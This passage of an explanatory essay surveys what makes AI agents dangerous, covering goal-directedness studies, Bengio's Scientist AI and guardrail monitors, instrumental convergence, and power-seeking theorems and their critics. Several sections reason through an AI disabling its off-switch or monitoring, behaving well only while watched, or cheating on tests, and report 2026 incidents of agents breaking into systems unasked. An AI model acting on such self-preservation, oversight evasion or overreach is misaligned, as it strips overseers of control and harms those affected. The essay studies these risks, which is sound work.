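The table compares the verdicts on four systems. The chatbot has the grades Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to ChatGPT-3.5, the coding agent has those they gave to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and the chess program has those they gave to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The thermostat's grades follow from their definitions.

| System | Intentional stance | Causal test | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
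|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Adds almost nothing | Fails, unless its designers count as part of it | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess program | Very useful | Passes if it searches ahead | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbot | Useful, but several goals fit | Depends on the effect in question | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | Useful, even for predicting how it handles obstacles | Usually passes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

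The thermostat gets the same efficacy grade as the coding agent because it controls something physical without a person in between. This looks odd, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their efficacy grades as rough heuristics, but it illustrates why they keep the dimensions separate. A thermostat can affect the physical world without understanding anything, while a chatbot may understand a great deal but can affect the world only through the people who read its replies.

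They also point out that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. On their scale, something that pursues no goal, or can't affect its surroundings at all, still isn't an agent to any degree.

The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed a similar profile in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024). He also includes autonomy and the power to affect the world directly, and adds goal-directedness, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A thermostat plausibly has a little goal-directedness and no ability to plan. A chess program plans well but acts only on the board. A chatbot can write a plan and explain the reasons for it, but someone else has to carry it out. A coding agent has at least some of all five properties. Because Dung includes acting for reasons, a system that scored high on his profile would have much of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky call sapience.

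Theories that tie the mind to a living body set a stricter standard for agency. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that an autonomous agent must produce and maintain itself through its own activity, generate its own goals, and be the lasting source of its interactions with the world. A bacterium meets all three conditions, but a language model fails the first two and partly fails the third, so they call it "a library-that-talks". Putting the model in a loop with tools would help with the third condition, but its goals would still come from its makers and users.

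Where a goal comes from matters for some questions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares a model playing a deceptive character to a person reading someone else's misleading script aloud. The listener may be deceived, but this isn't evidence that the person reading came up with the plan. The goal's origin matters less for predicting what a system will do while it has the goal. A guided missile, for example, corrects its course when its target moves, even though it didn't choose the target.

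### Block towers and how hard a model tries

A system can have an ability and make little use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal someone gives them. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*max − *R*₀),

where *R* is the system's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*max is the result it would get by making full use of its own abilities. A score of 1 means that it does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A weak model that does its best can therefore score 1.

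In one task, the model has three to five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall and has to stack the two tallest. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres in total height and the tallest pair averages 17.5. Suppose a separate test shows that a model measures well enough to reach 17.3, but its towers average only 16.5. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

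The gap between one block and the next tallest averages about 0.8 centimetres, which is roughly the error in a single reading. Averaging nine readings would cut that error to a third.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it had to build the towers step by step. One action in five went wrong at random, and one update in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

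Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but didn't. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, although no block in the test could be that tall.

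GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given plan, but when it also had to make the plan, it did no better than the other models. Overall, a model's ability was a poor guide to its goal-directedness. The ranking of the models by goal-directedness stayed much the same from task to task, and it roughly matched the results of a persistence test in which a tower kept collapsing and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even when encouraged it fell well short of what it could do.

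A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers often train models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead. The study measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal in the prompt. It also left out models trained to reason at length, because they kept inventing the results of their own actions. Developers now train agents on long tasks, so these scores are probably a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

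A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also looked inside the network, using probes to test for information about the goal in an agent's activations before and after it reasoned. The researchers also changed the agent's surroundings in controlled ways. Its behaviour held up when the changes didn't make the task harder, and when it had to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it, which raises doubt about whether it was really pursuing the goal.

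### An AI that answers and wants nothing

If ability can exist without goal-directedness, someone might try to build a system with as much understanding as possible and no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, set up the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

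They hold that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Each comes in degrees, and removing any one of them should prevent most ways of losing control. A system is goal-directed, in their sense, if it prefers one outcome to another when the evidence favours neither. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous has no such preference if its developers train it only to give accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if they count errors about cancer double.

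By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text isn't goal-directed, although it can imitate people who are. Developers usually add goal-directedness later, through reinforcement learning and training on instructions. Even without that training, scaffolding can put a goal in the model's input and act on its predictions of what a person with that goal would do.

Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each a probability in light of the data. An inference machine then uses all the theories to answer questions, weighting each by its probability:

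*P*(answer) = Σ *P*(theory) × *P*(answer | theory).

Suppose people in a town are falling ill. The world model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a contaminated well and 0.3 to an infection spreading between people. Someone asks whether closing the well would end the outbreak within two weeks. The probability that it would is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second, so the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. The machine doesn't recommend closing the well, and it doesn't remember the question when it answers the next one.

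The design also separates what people say from what is true. A language model trained on the town's newspapers might learn to write that the water is safe, because officials keep saying so. Scientist AI would treat the officials' statement as an event to explain. They might have said it because the water is safe, because they were mistaken, or because they wanted to avoid a panic.

Science also needs experiments, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can design them using only probabilities, even though choosing an experiment looks like the work of an agent. In the town, the uncertainty between the two theories is 0.88 bits, calculated with the entropy formula that Penn and colleagues applied to animals' displays. Suppose a test of the well water comes out positive 95% of the time if the well is the cause and 5% of the time if it isn't. By the same formula, the test would reduce the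 uncertainty to 0.26 bits on average. A system can rank a hundred possible tests this way without caring which one people carry out.

### How goals could creep back in

Even an answer can affect events. If people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar problem in a system that recommends articles. Its designers try to prevent it from manipulating readers by rewarding it for *predicted* clicks instead of real ones. But if the predictions are based on data about how readers respond to recommendations, the system's behaviour will still adapt to how its recommendations change readers' opinions.

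Bengio and colleagues therefore want a training objective that doesn't depend on what happens after the system gives its answers. Each question would have one correct probability, given the data and the theories, so the system couldn't choose an answer for its effects. People could also ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its forecast. But a real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and the safety of the design depends partly on what kind of errors it makes. Random errors should shrink with more computing power, but if the errors lean towards answers with some particular effect, the system would have acquired something like a goal.

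The more direct route is for a person to add the goals. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with the same short loop of questions and actions that Herd described in 2024. They propose using a second copy as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an answer would lead to harm and blocks the answer if that probability exceeds a set limit. The same guardrail could check the actions of ordinary AI agents, provided it was at least as capable as they were. But it would not stop a user who had their own copy of Scientist AI and switched off the guardrail.

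The short-term plan is to turn an existing leading model into a guardrail by training it further. The long-term aim is to train a Scientist AI from scratch, and nobody seems to have built a full one yet. The proposal is strong evidence that we can coherently describe great understanding without goals, but only weak evidence that such a system can be built or would be as useful as an agent.

### Why tools become agents

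The hope of keeping AI as a tool is older than language models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and leaves the driving to a person. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents for two reasons.

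One reason to let a system act alone is economic. If a person has to approve every step, the system can work only as fast as that person. In some jobs, such as trading shares within milliseconds, waiting for approval makes the system useless. In others, the person adds cost and, eventually, mistakes. A company that lets its system act alone will therefore tend to outcompete one that doesn't.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will also be better at *understanding*, because learning and thinking involve choices too. A system has to choose which data to look at, which calculations to run and when to stop. Suppose engineers want to know, to the nearest kilogram, what load will break a beam, and they know it is between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. A learner that chooses each load can halve the range every time and needs about 10 tests, while one that gets results for loads chosen at random will typically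 need a thousand or more.

This is a good argument that choosing one's data helps, but a weaker argument for goals in the outside world. A system like Scientist AI could calculate that 500 kilograms is the most informative load and leave the testing to the engineers, who would still need only 10 tests. Choosing what to calculate next does serve the aim of an accurate answer, but a system can pursue that aim without being disposed to change anything outside itself. Gwern's argument gets stronger as the number of tests grows. Engineers can run 10 tests chosen by a machine, but they can't run 10 million, so somebody will then want to connect the machine to the laboratory.

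### Long tasks and wanting

In his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that systems that become good at long tasks will also come to have goals, whether or not anyone asks for them. A system wants something in this sense if it keeps steering towards it despite a wide range of obstacles, regardless of whether it has feelings. In an example Soares takes from Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

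Long real-world projects keep going wrong in ways nobody planned for. A system that switches targets after each setback won't finish, so one that reliably finishes must return to the same target each time. A complete plan made in advance would be too large to write. If each of 50 stages can go right or wrong, and each outcome calls for a different response, the plan needs about 10¹⁵ branches. Someone therefore has to keep looking at what has happened and working out the next step.

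A tool can contribute to a long project without wanting anything, because a person can be the one who keeps returning to the goal. An architect may ask a chatbot for advice every day for a year. Together they keep working toward a finished building because the architect remembers that goal and starts each new conversation. If she loses interest, the project ends. Soares's argument applies to a system that does the whole job alone.

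Even then, it reveals little about how far the wanting extends. In the behavioural sense, a coding agent that tries five ways to fix a program wants the program to work. But it may stop as soon as the tests pass and do nothing to ensure that anyone runs the program again. Soares worries that training for persistence will produce systems that steer towards something other than what their developers intended. That is possible, but persistence at assigned tasks doesn't establish it.

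His claim is also close to true by definition, as he more or less admits, because finishing a long task despite obstacles is a case of steering past obstacles. It is still useful as a warning to people who hope for an AI that can run a company for a year but has nothing resembling a goal. It also makes wanting something researchers can test. The collapsing tower in the study by Everitt and colleagues is a small test of wanting in this sense.

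### Does understanding require agency, produce it or attract it?

The claim that understanding *entails* agency is the easiest to reject, at least for understanding in the thin sense. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, imagine a simple chatbot that phones a restaurant to book a table. It has a plan, and so a little agency, but it may follow a fixed script and has hardly any understanding. A language model that reads almost as well as a person has no intentions and produces text only when prompted. If understanding language required intentions, the booking program would understand more than the language model, which is absurd.

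Acting can help a system *acquire* understanding, but it isn't always necessary. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in which one kitten walked around and pulled the other along in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements by sight. Acting also helps separate causes from coincidences, since two theories may fit everything an observer has seen and differ only about what would happen if somebody intervened. But the learner can often rely on other people's interventions. The Othello networks learned the state of the board from records of games they hadn't played, and Scientist AI could read about experiments that people had done.

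Therefore, only Herd's active kind of understanding entails agency, and even then the system need not have a goal beyond understanding.

Whether understanding *tends to produce* agency is harder to settle. It might do so through imitation. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well must also predict what such people will do next. This lets the model play an agent, but something still has to prompt it to do so. The block-tower results are some evidence against a close link, because the more able models weren't reliably more goal-directed. Soares's argument doesn't establish a link either, because it starts from success at long tasks rather than from understanding.

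Understanding still supplies most of what an agent needs. A system that understands the world well can estimate how likely each outcome is after each action. To turn it into a planner, a programmer only has to assign values to the outcomes and add a few lines of code that pick the action with the highest expected value. As understanding improves, people have less to add to make such a system an agent, so it may be a mistake to look for a point at which understanding turns into agency by itself.

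The best supported of the three claims is that people *will add* agency because it pays. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI companies now put much of their effort into general-purpose agents, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that the software company Salesforce aimed for a billion agents in use by the end of 2025. Karnofsky's own example of a tool was Google Maps, but Google's parent company now also owns Waymo, whose cars choose the route and then drive it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate those cars 4 out of 5 for autonomy.

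Agency is only partly as easy to "bolt on" as Herd suggests. A programmer can write the loop in an afternoon, and hobbyists did so in 2023 with programs such as AutoGPT, which often repeated steps without making progress. The models in the block-tower study also ran in a loop, and most still gave up too early. Persistence seems to take further training, which costs money and which a developer could decide not to do.

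Customers also want only a limited kind of agency. They want a system that finishes the job they gave it, and few would pay for one that takes up projects of its own. Some uses don't need an agent at all. A doctor, for example, may want a second opinion without wanting the system to write the prescription. Commercial pressure will therefore produce many agents without eliminating tools. But design alone can't prevent anyone from turning a capable tool into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues accept that this would also take laws, incentives and international treaties.

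## What makes an AI system dangerous

Turning a tool into an agent doesn't by itself make it dangerous. A coding agent that can edit only one file may do far less harm than a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas. AI could contribute to a catastrophe through misuse, error, the pursuit of a goal, or people gradually handing over their decisions to it. Of these, only the pursuit of a goal requires the system to be an agent.

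A chatbot can help someone poison a town's water just by answering questions, so misuse doesn't require the AI system to have agency. Errors don't require it either. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system, which had no aims, misclassified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. If an AI system with the same fault controlled missiles directly, it would meet the working definition of a dangerous AI even though it understood almost nothing.

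A different case is a system that switches off the software monitoring it because it would otherwise fail at its task. It chooses an action for its expected effect, which is what agency means here. The system doesn't have to be conscious for the monitoring to stop, and the same is true of the false alarm and the poisoned water.

### Handing over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. Its starting point is that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. People can buy things such as coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it.

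People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' need for human work matters at least as much, though it is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Even cruel governments have depended on their people, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, this protection weakens. Competition favours companies that let AI act alone, as Gwern argued. A government that raises most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to influence the law, which makes the change harder to reverse. Young people who expect AI to take over accountancy may not train as accountants, which makes the handover more likely. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but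 no longer influence what the economy produces. In the worse one, they can't afford land or energy because AI companies outbid them.

Gradual loss of control could involve agents, which would probably speed it up. But it could also happen with systems that only give advice, if the advice were so good that managers and ministers always took it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many systems rather than one. We might therefore be in danger even if we examined every AI system and found none of them dangerous.

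The scenario makes large assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. If millions of people lost their incomes, the companies that pay for AI development might lose their customers, and progress could stall. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI-run businesses would trade with one another, but such an economy is much further from anything we have seen than a company that stops checking its software's decisions.

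### Instrumental convergence

The best-known argument that an AI agent would be dangerous doesn't assume that anyone gave it a bad goal. Bostrom made this argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, alongside the orthogonality thesis. He built on two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

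An agent with a long-term goal can do more to achieve it if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would work towards something else. Money, computing power and better technology would help with most goals, so it has a reason to acquire those too. Bostrom calls these aims convergent because agents with very different final goals would share them. They are dangerous because people need many of the same resources and may want to switch the agent off or change its goal.

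Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but doing so helps people achieve many of their goals.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a system completes its task with a probability of 0.9 if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is

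0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If it disables the switch, its chance of success goes back up to 0.9, a gain of 0.09. A system that values only success should therefore disable the switch whenever doing so lowers that chance by less than 0.09. If the tampering took time and reduced its chance by 0.03, for example, it would still end up with 0.87.

The gain from tampering is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of a switch-off, so it grows as the system becomes more capable and as people become more likely to switch it off. But supervision can reverse the result. If people detect tampering with probability *d* and always respond by shutting the system down, its chance of success after tampering is 0.9 × (1 − *d*). This is better than the 0.81 it has without tampering only if *d* is below 10%.

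Suppose the system also values leaving the switch alone as much as an extra *v* in its chance of success. It will leave the switch alone if 0.81 + *v* is more than 0.9, so *v* only has to exceed 0.09. Obedience needn't be its main aim. But a fixed value can be too small in another situation. If the chance of a switch-off were 60%, the system would succeed only 36% of the time by leaving the switch alone, and *v* would have to exceed 0.54. Designers could try to make obedience outweigh any possible gain, but they would still have to define obedience. A system that only avoids touching the switch could talk the engineer out of using it, and one that only avoids disobeying orders could prevent orders from reaching it.

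Limiting the goal has a different effect. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building up power or inventing new technology would delay the milk. But she may have a reason to avoid being switched off, since the gain of 0.09 remains if someone might switch her off on the way to the shop. It disappears only if nobody would switch her off before she had delivered the milk.

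A limited goal limits how much an agent can gain from more power. An agent with a 0.9 chance of delivering the milk can improve that chance by at most 0.1, however much power it acquires, whereas one that wants as many paperclips as possible always has more to gain. But if the milk agent had no reason to save effort, it might still go to great lengths to raise its chance from 0.999 to 0.9999. A safe goal would have to limit how hard the agent tries as well as what it is trying to do.

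### A theorem about power

Examples with a switch don't show how common the incentive is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, investigated this mathematically. They represent an agent's surroundings as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another with known probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward over time. They define the power of a state *s* as

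POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a reward function, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward an agent can expect under *R* if it starts in *s*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight of later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that, and the fraction converts the total into a reward per step.

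Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent is permanently off, it always gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, it picks the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. More options give the agent more power, even though no particular goal rewards having options.

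The main theorem depends on symmetry. Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, only a quarter give shutdown the highest reward, so staying on is best in the rest. With 999 other states, shutdown would be best in one assignment out of a thousand. Similarly, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive in the video game *Pac-Man*, although most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

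The theorem covers optimal agents in finite environments, and trained networks are rarely optimal. It also counts every way of assigning the rewards equally, while developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They add that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others, which matters most for people.

### What the critics dispute

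Gallow objects that a thing can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would demand too much of them and probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same distinction in Bostrom's thesis. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the fear of power-seeking AI.

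In his own calculation, Gallow also draws the desires of the agent, Sia, at random, but he allows her to care about what she does as well as where she ends up. She might, for example, prefer to keep calculating digits of π rather than take time off to seize the world's computers. In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three actions, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

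He does find that Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and give her more choices later. The last tendency resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but it isn't a tendency to survive. Suppose Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Playing opens up more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. Also, an action that is more likely than another may still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either.

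Even the tendency to keep one's goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal isn't neglecting any goal it still has.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none, but this is harmless unless those are its only options. It would be alarming if almost any agent did better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, but many would not. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin suggests, only half-jokingly, that a basic income for AI systems could remove the danger.

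This is a good objection to the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to take everything. It is less effective against the switch-off example, where the agent either disables the switch or leaves it alone, and disabling it raises the chance of success from 0.81 to 0.9. Sharadin could add that such reasons may be weak and that other reasons may outweigh them, as the value of obeying did above.

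Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks it may not help us predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A fortune may be more useful for one goal and a good reputation for another. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, presumably because total control would serve almost any goal better than money or reputation would.

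The critics have shown that intelligence plus an unknown goal doesn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, but this doesn't make powerful agents safe, since a single sufficiently capable agent with an open-ended goal could cause one. Random goals are also a poor guide to real systems, because developers train models on human writing and then on particular tasks. This training could make them more obedient than an agent with random goals, or more persistent in completing tasks. Gallow concludes that determining its effects will take empirical work.

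### Agents with goals written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents built on language models are safer than the ones Bostrom imagined. They start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates, which assume that AGI arrives. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does, and a 65% chance that some systems will then meet situations that lead them to seek power. He put the chance that this would permanently disempower humanity at 40%, and the chance that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. The product is about 10%, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should reduce roughly tenfold.

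They base their case on how older agents acquired goals. Researchers once tried to teach a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick over instead. In another experiment, an agent learned to collect apples, along with shields for protection, in a world full of monsters. It kept collecting shields after researchers moved it to a world without monsters. An agent trained in this way might come to want power for its own sake because power had been useful during training.

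A language agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file. A language model reads the file and writes the next plan. The owner can write a goal such as "put the red brick on the blue one", and the model is unlikely to take this as a request to turn the brick over. People can also read the plan before the system acts on it. All of this holds even if the agent only behaves as though it has beliefs and desires.

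This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes its instructions absurdly literally. It is less reassuring about the agents of 2026, because developers now train the underlying models with rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic's model learned to cheat on programming tests through such training, and its wider misalignment didn't come from a sentence in a goal file. So the file may not contain everything that guides the agent. An agent that faithfully follows its owner's instructions will also do so when the owner is a terrorist. When the critic Yum raised this problem, Kirk-Giannini answered that the original claim was about people losing control of AI, not about misuse.

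### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the danger of an AI system depends on how much power people give it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as organisations learned to use them. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People can limit that power with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs.

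On this view, the paperclip machine would never be in a position to destroy the world, because a company wouldn't put a system in charge of its factories if the system had already misread simple instructions in a smaller job. Narayanan and Kapoor also look beyond the model to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims, so email filters may offer better protection than changes to the model.

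In the switch-off example, these controls work by making tampering harder or more likely to be detected. They can make a system safe even if success is its only goal. But they may fail against a system that behaves well in small jobs because it is being watched, then behaves differently once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, and a catastrophe caused by misaligned goals as speculative.

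Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about competition. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much future work to consist of supervising AI, partly because accidents are bad for business. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on supervision to lose to those that don't. Both could be right about different industries. A driverless car that kills someone can ruin its maker, so the company has a strong reason to be careful. A bank that lets AI make slightly unfair lending decisions may just make more money. The incidents of 2026, in which agents got past their developers' restrictions, also suggest that good controls are hard to build.

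### Where developers draw the line

AI companies have to decide which models need extra protection before anyone settles these arguments, and they mostly base the decision on what a model can do in a particular domain. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open up new routes. Severe harm means, for instance, the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

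In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, with tools but without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development because it could do harm inside the company. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

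Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on whom the model could help and what they could make. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree. CB-2 covers help that would let groups with more expertise make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

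None of these definitions mentions sapience, and there are good reasons to leave it out. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a protected computer or corrects a mistake in a laboratory procedure, but they have no agreed test for sapience. Whether the model is sapient also wouldn't change what a poisoner could do with its advice. A chatbot in the strict sense could reach CB-1 or even CB-2, because both levels concern help given to people.

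OpenAI's Critical level comes closer to describing an agent, though it doesn't use the word. A system that turns a broad goal into a complete attack must plan, act and respond to obstacles. But a capability threshold measures only whether a model can do this when someone asks. It can't show whether the model would ever attack a target without being asked.

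## Proposed dividing lines, tested on the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. Until then, arguments about what separates a dangerous AI from a chatbot had relied mostly on thought experiments and laboratory tests. Researchers had proposed at least five dividing lines: acting through tools over long tasks, lasting memory and continual learning, situational awareness, goals that outlast the assigned task, and the ability to improve AI systems.

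The incidents of 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, so we can't tell from them which systems could cause one. But they are good evidence of how a system comes to act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, which is the other half of the working definition of a dangerous AI.

### Acting through tools over long tasks

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to act puts some language models in a separate class. It describes such a system as a model plus a harness, also called scaffolding. A harness changes the model's circumstances. But it helps little if the model goes wrong after ten steps, so finishing long tasks also involves a threshold effect in accuracy per step.

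METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can finish. It pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

*P*(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the usual S-shaped function. The 50% time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the curve passes 50%. If β were 0.6, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% chance at a task that takes a person about 3 hours, and a 23% chance at one that takes 64 hours.

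METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at least four doublings in about 15 months. METR gave only a lower limit because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns against some common misreadings. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 16 hours, since agents usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

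The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can check the result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

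OpenAI's figures for its own research work are also much lower. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A curve through the two recent figures would pass 50% for tasks of a little over two hours.

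Ramez Naam, a technology writer, takes such data as proof that the best-known charts mislead people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that automatically scored tests favour clearly defined problems, and that the gap between the charts and real work is widening. Part of the gap exists because METR's times come from people who are new to each task, and an experienced employee gets more done in two hours than a new hire does. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved. But a sevenfold difference is large, so the 16-hour figure is best read as a measure of self-contained software tasks.

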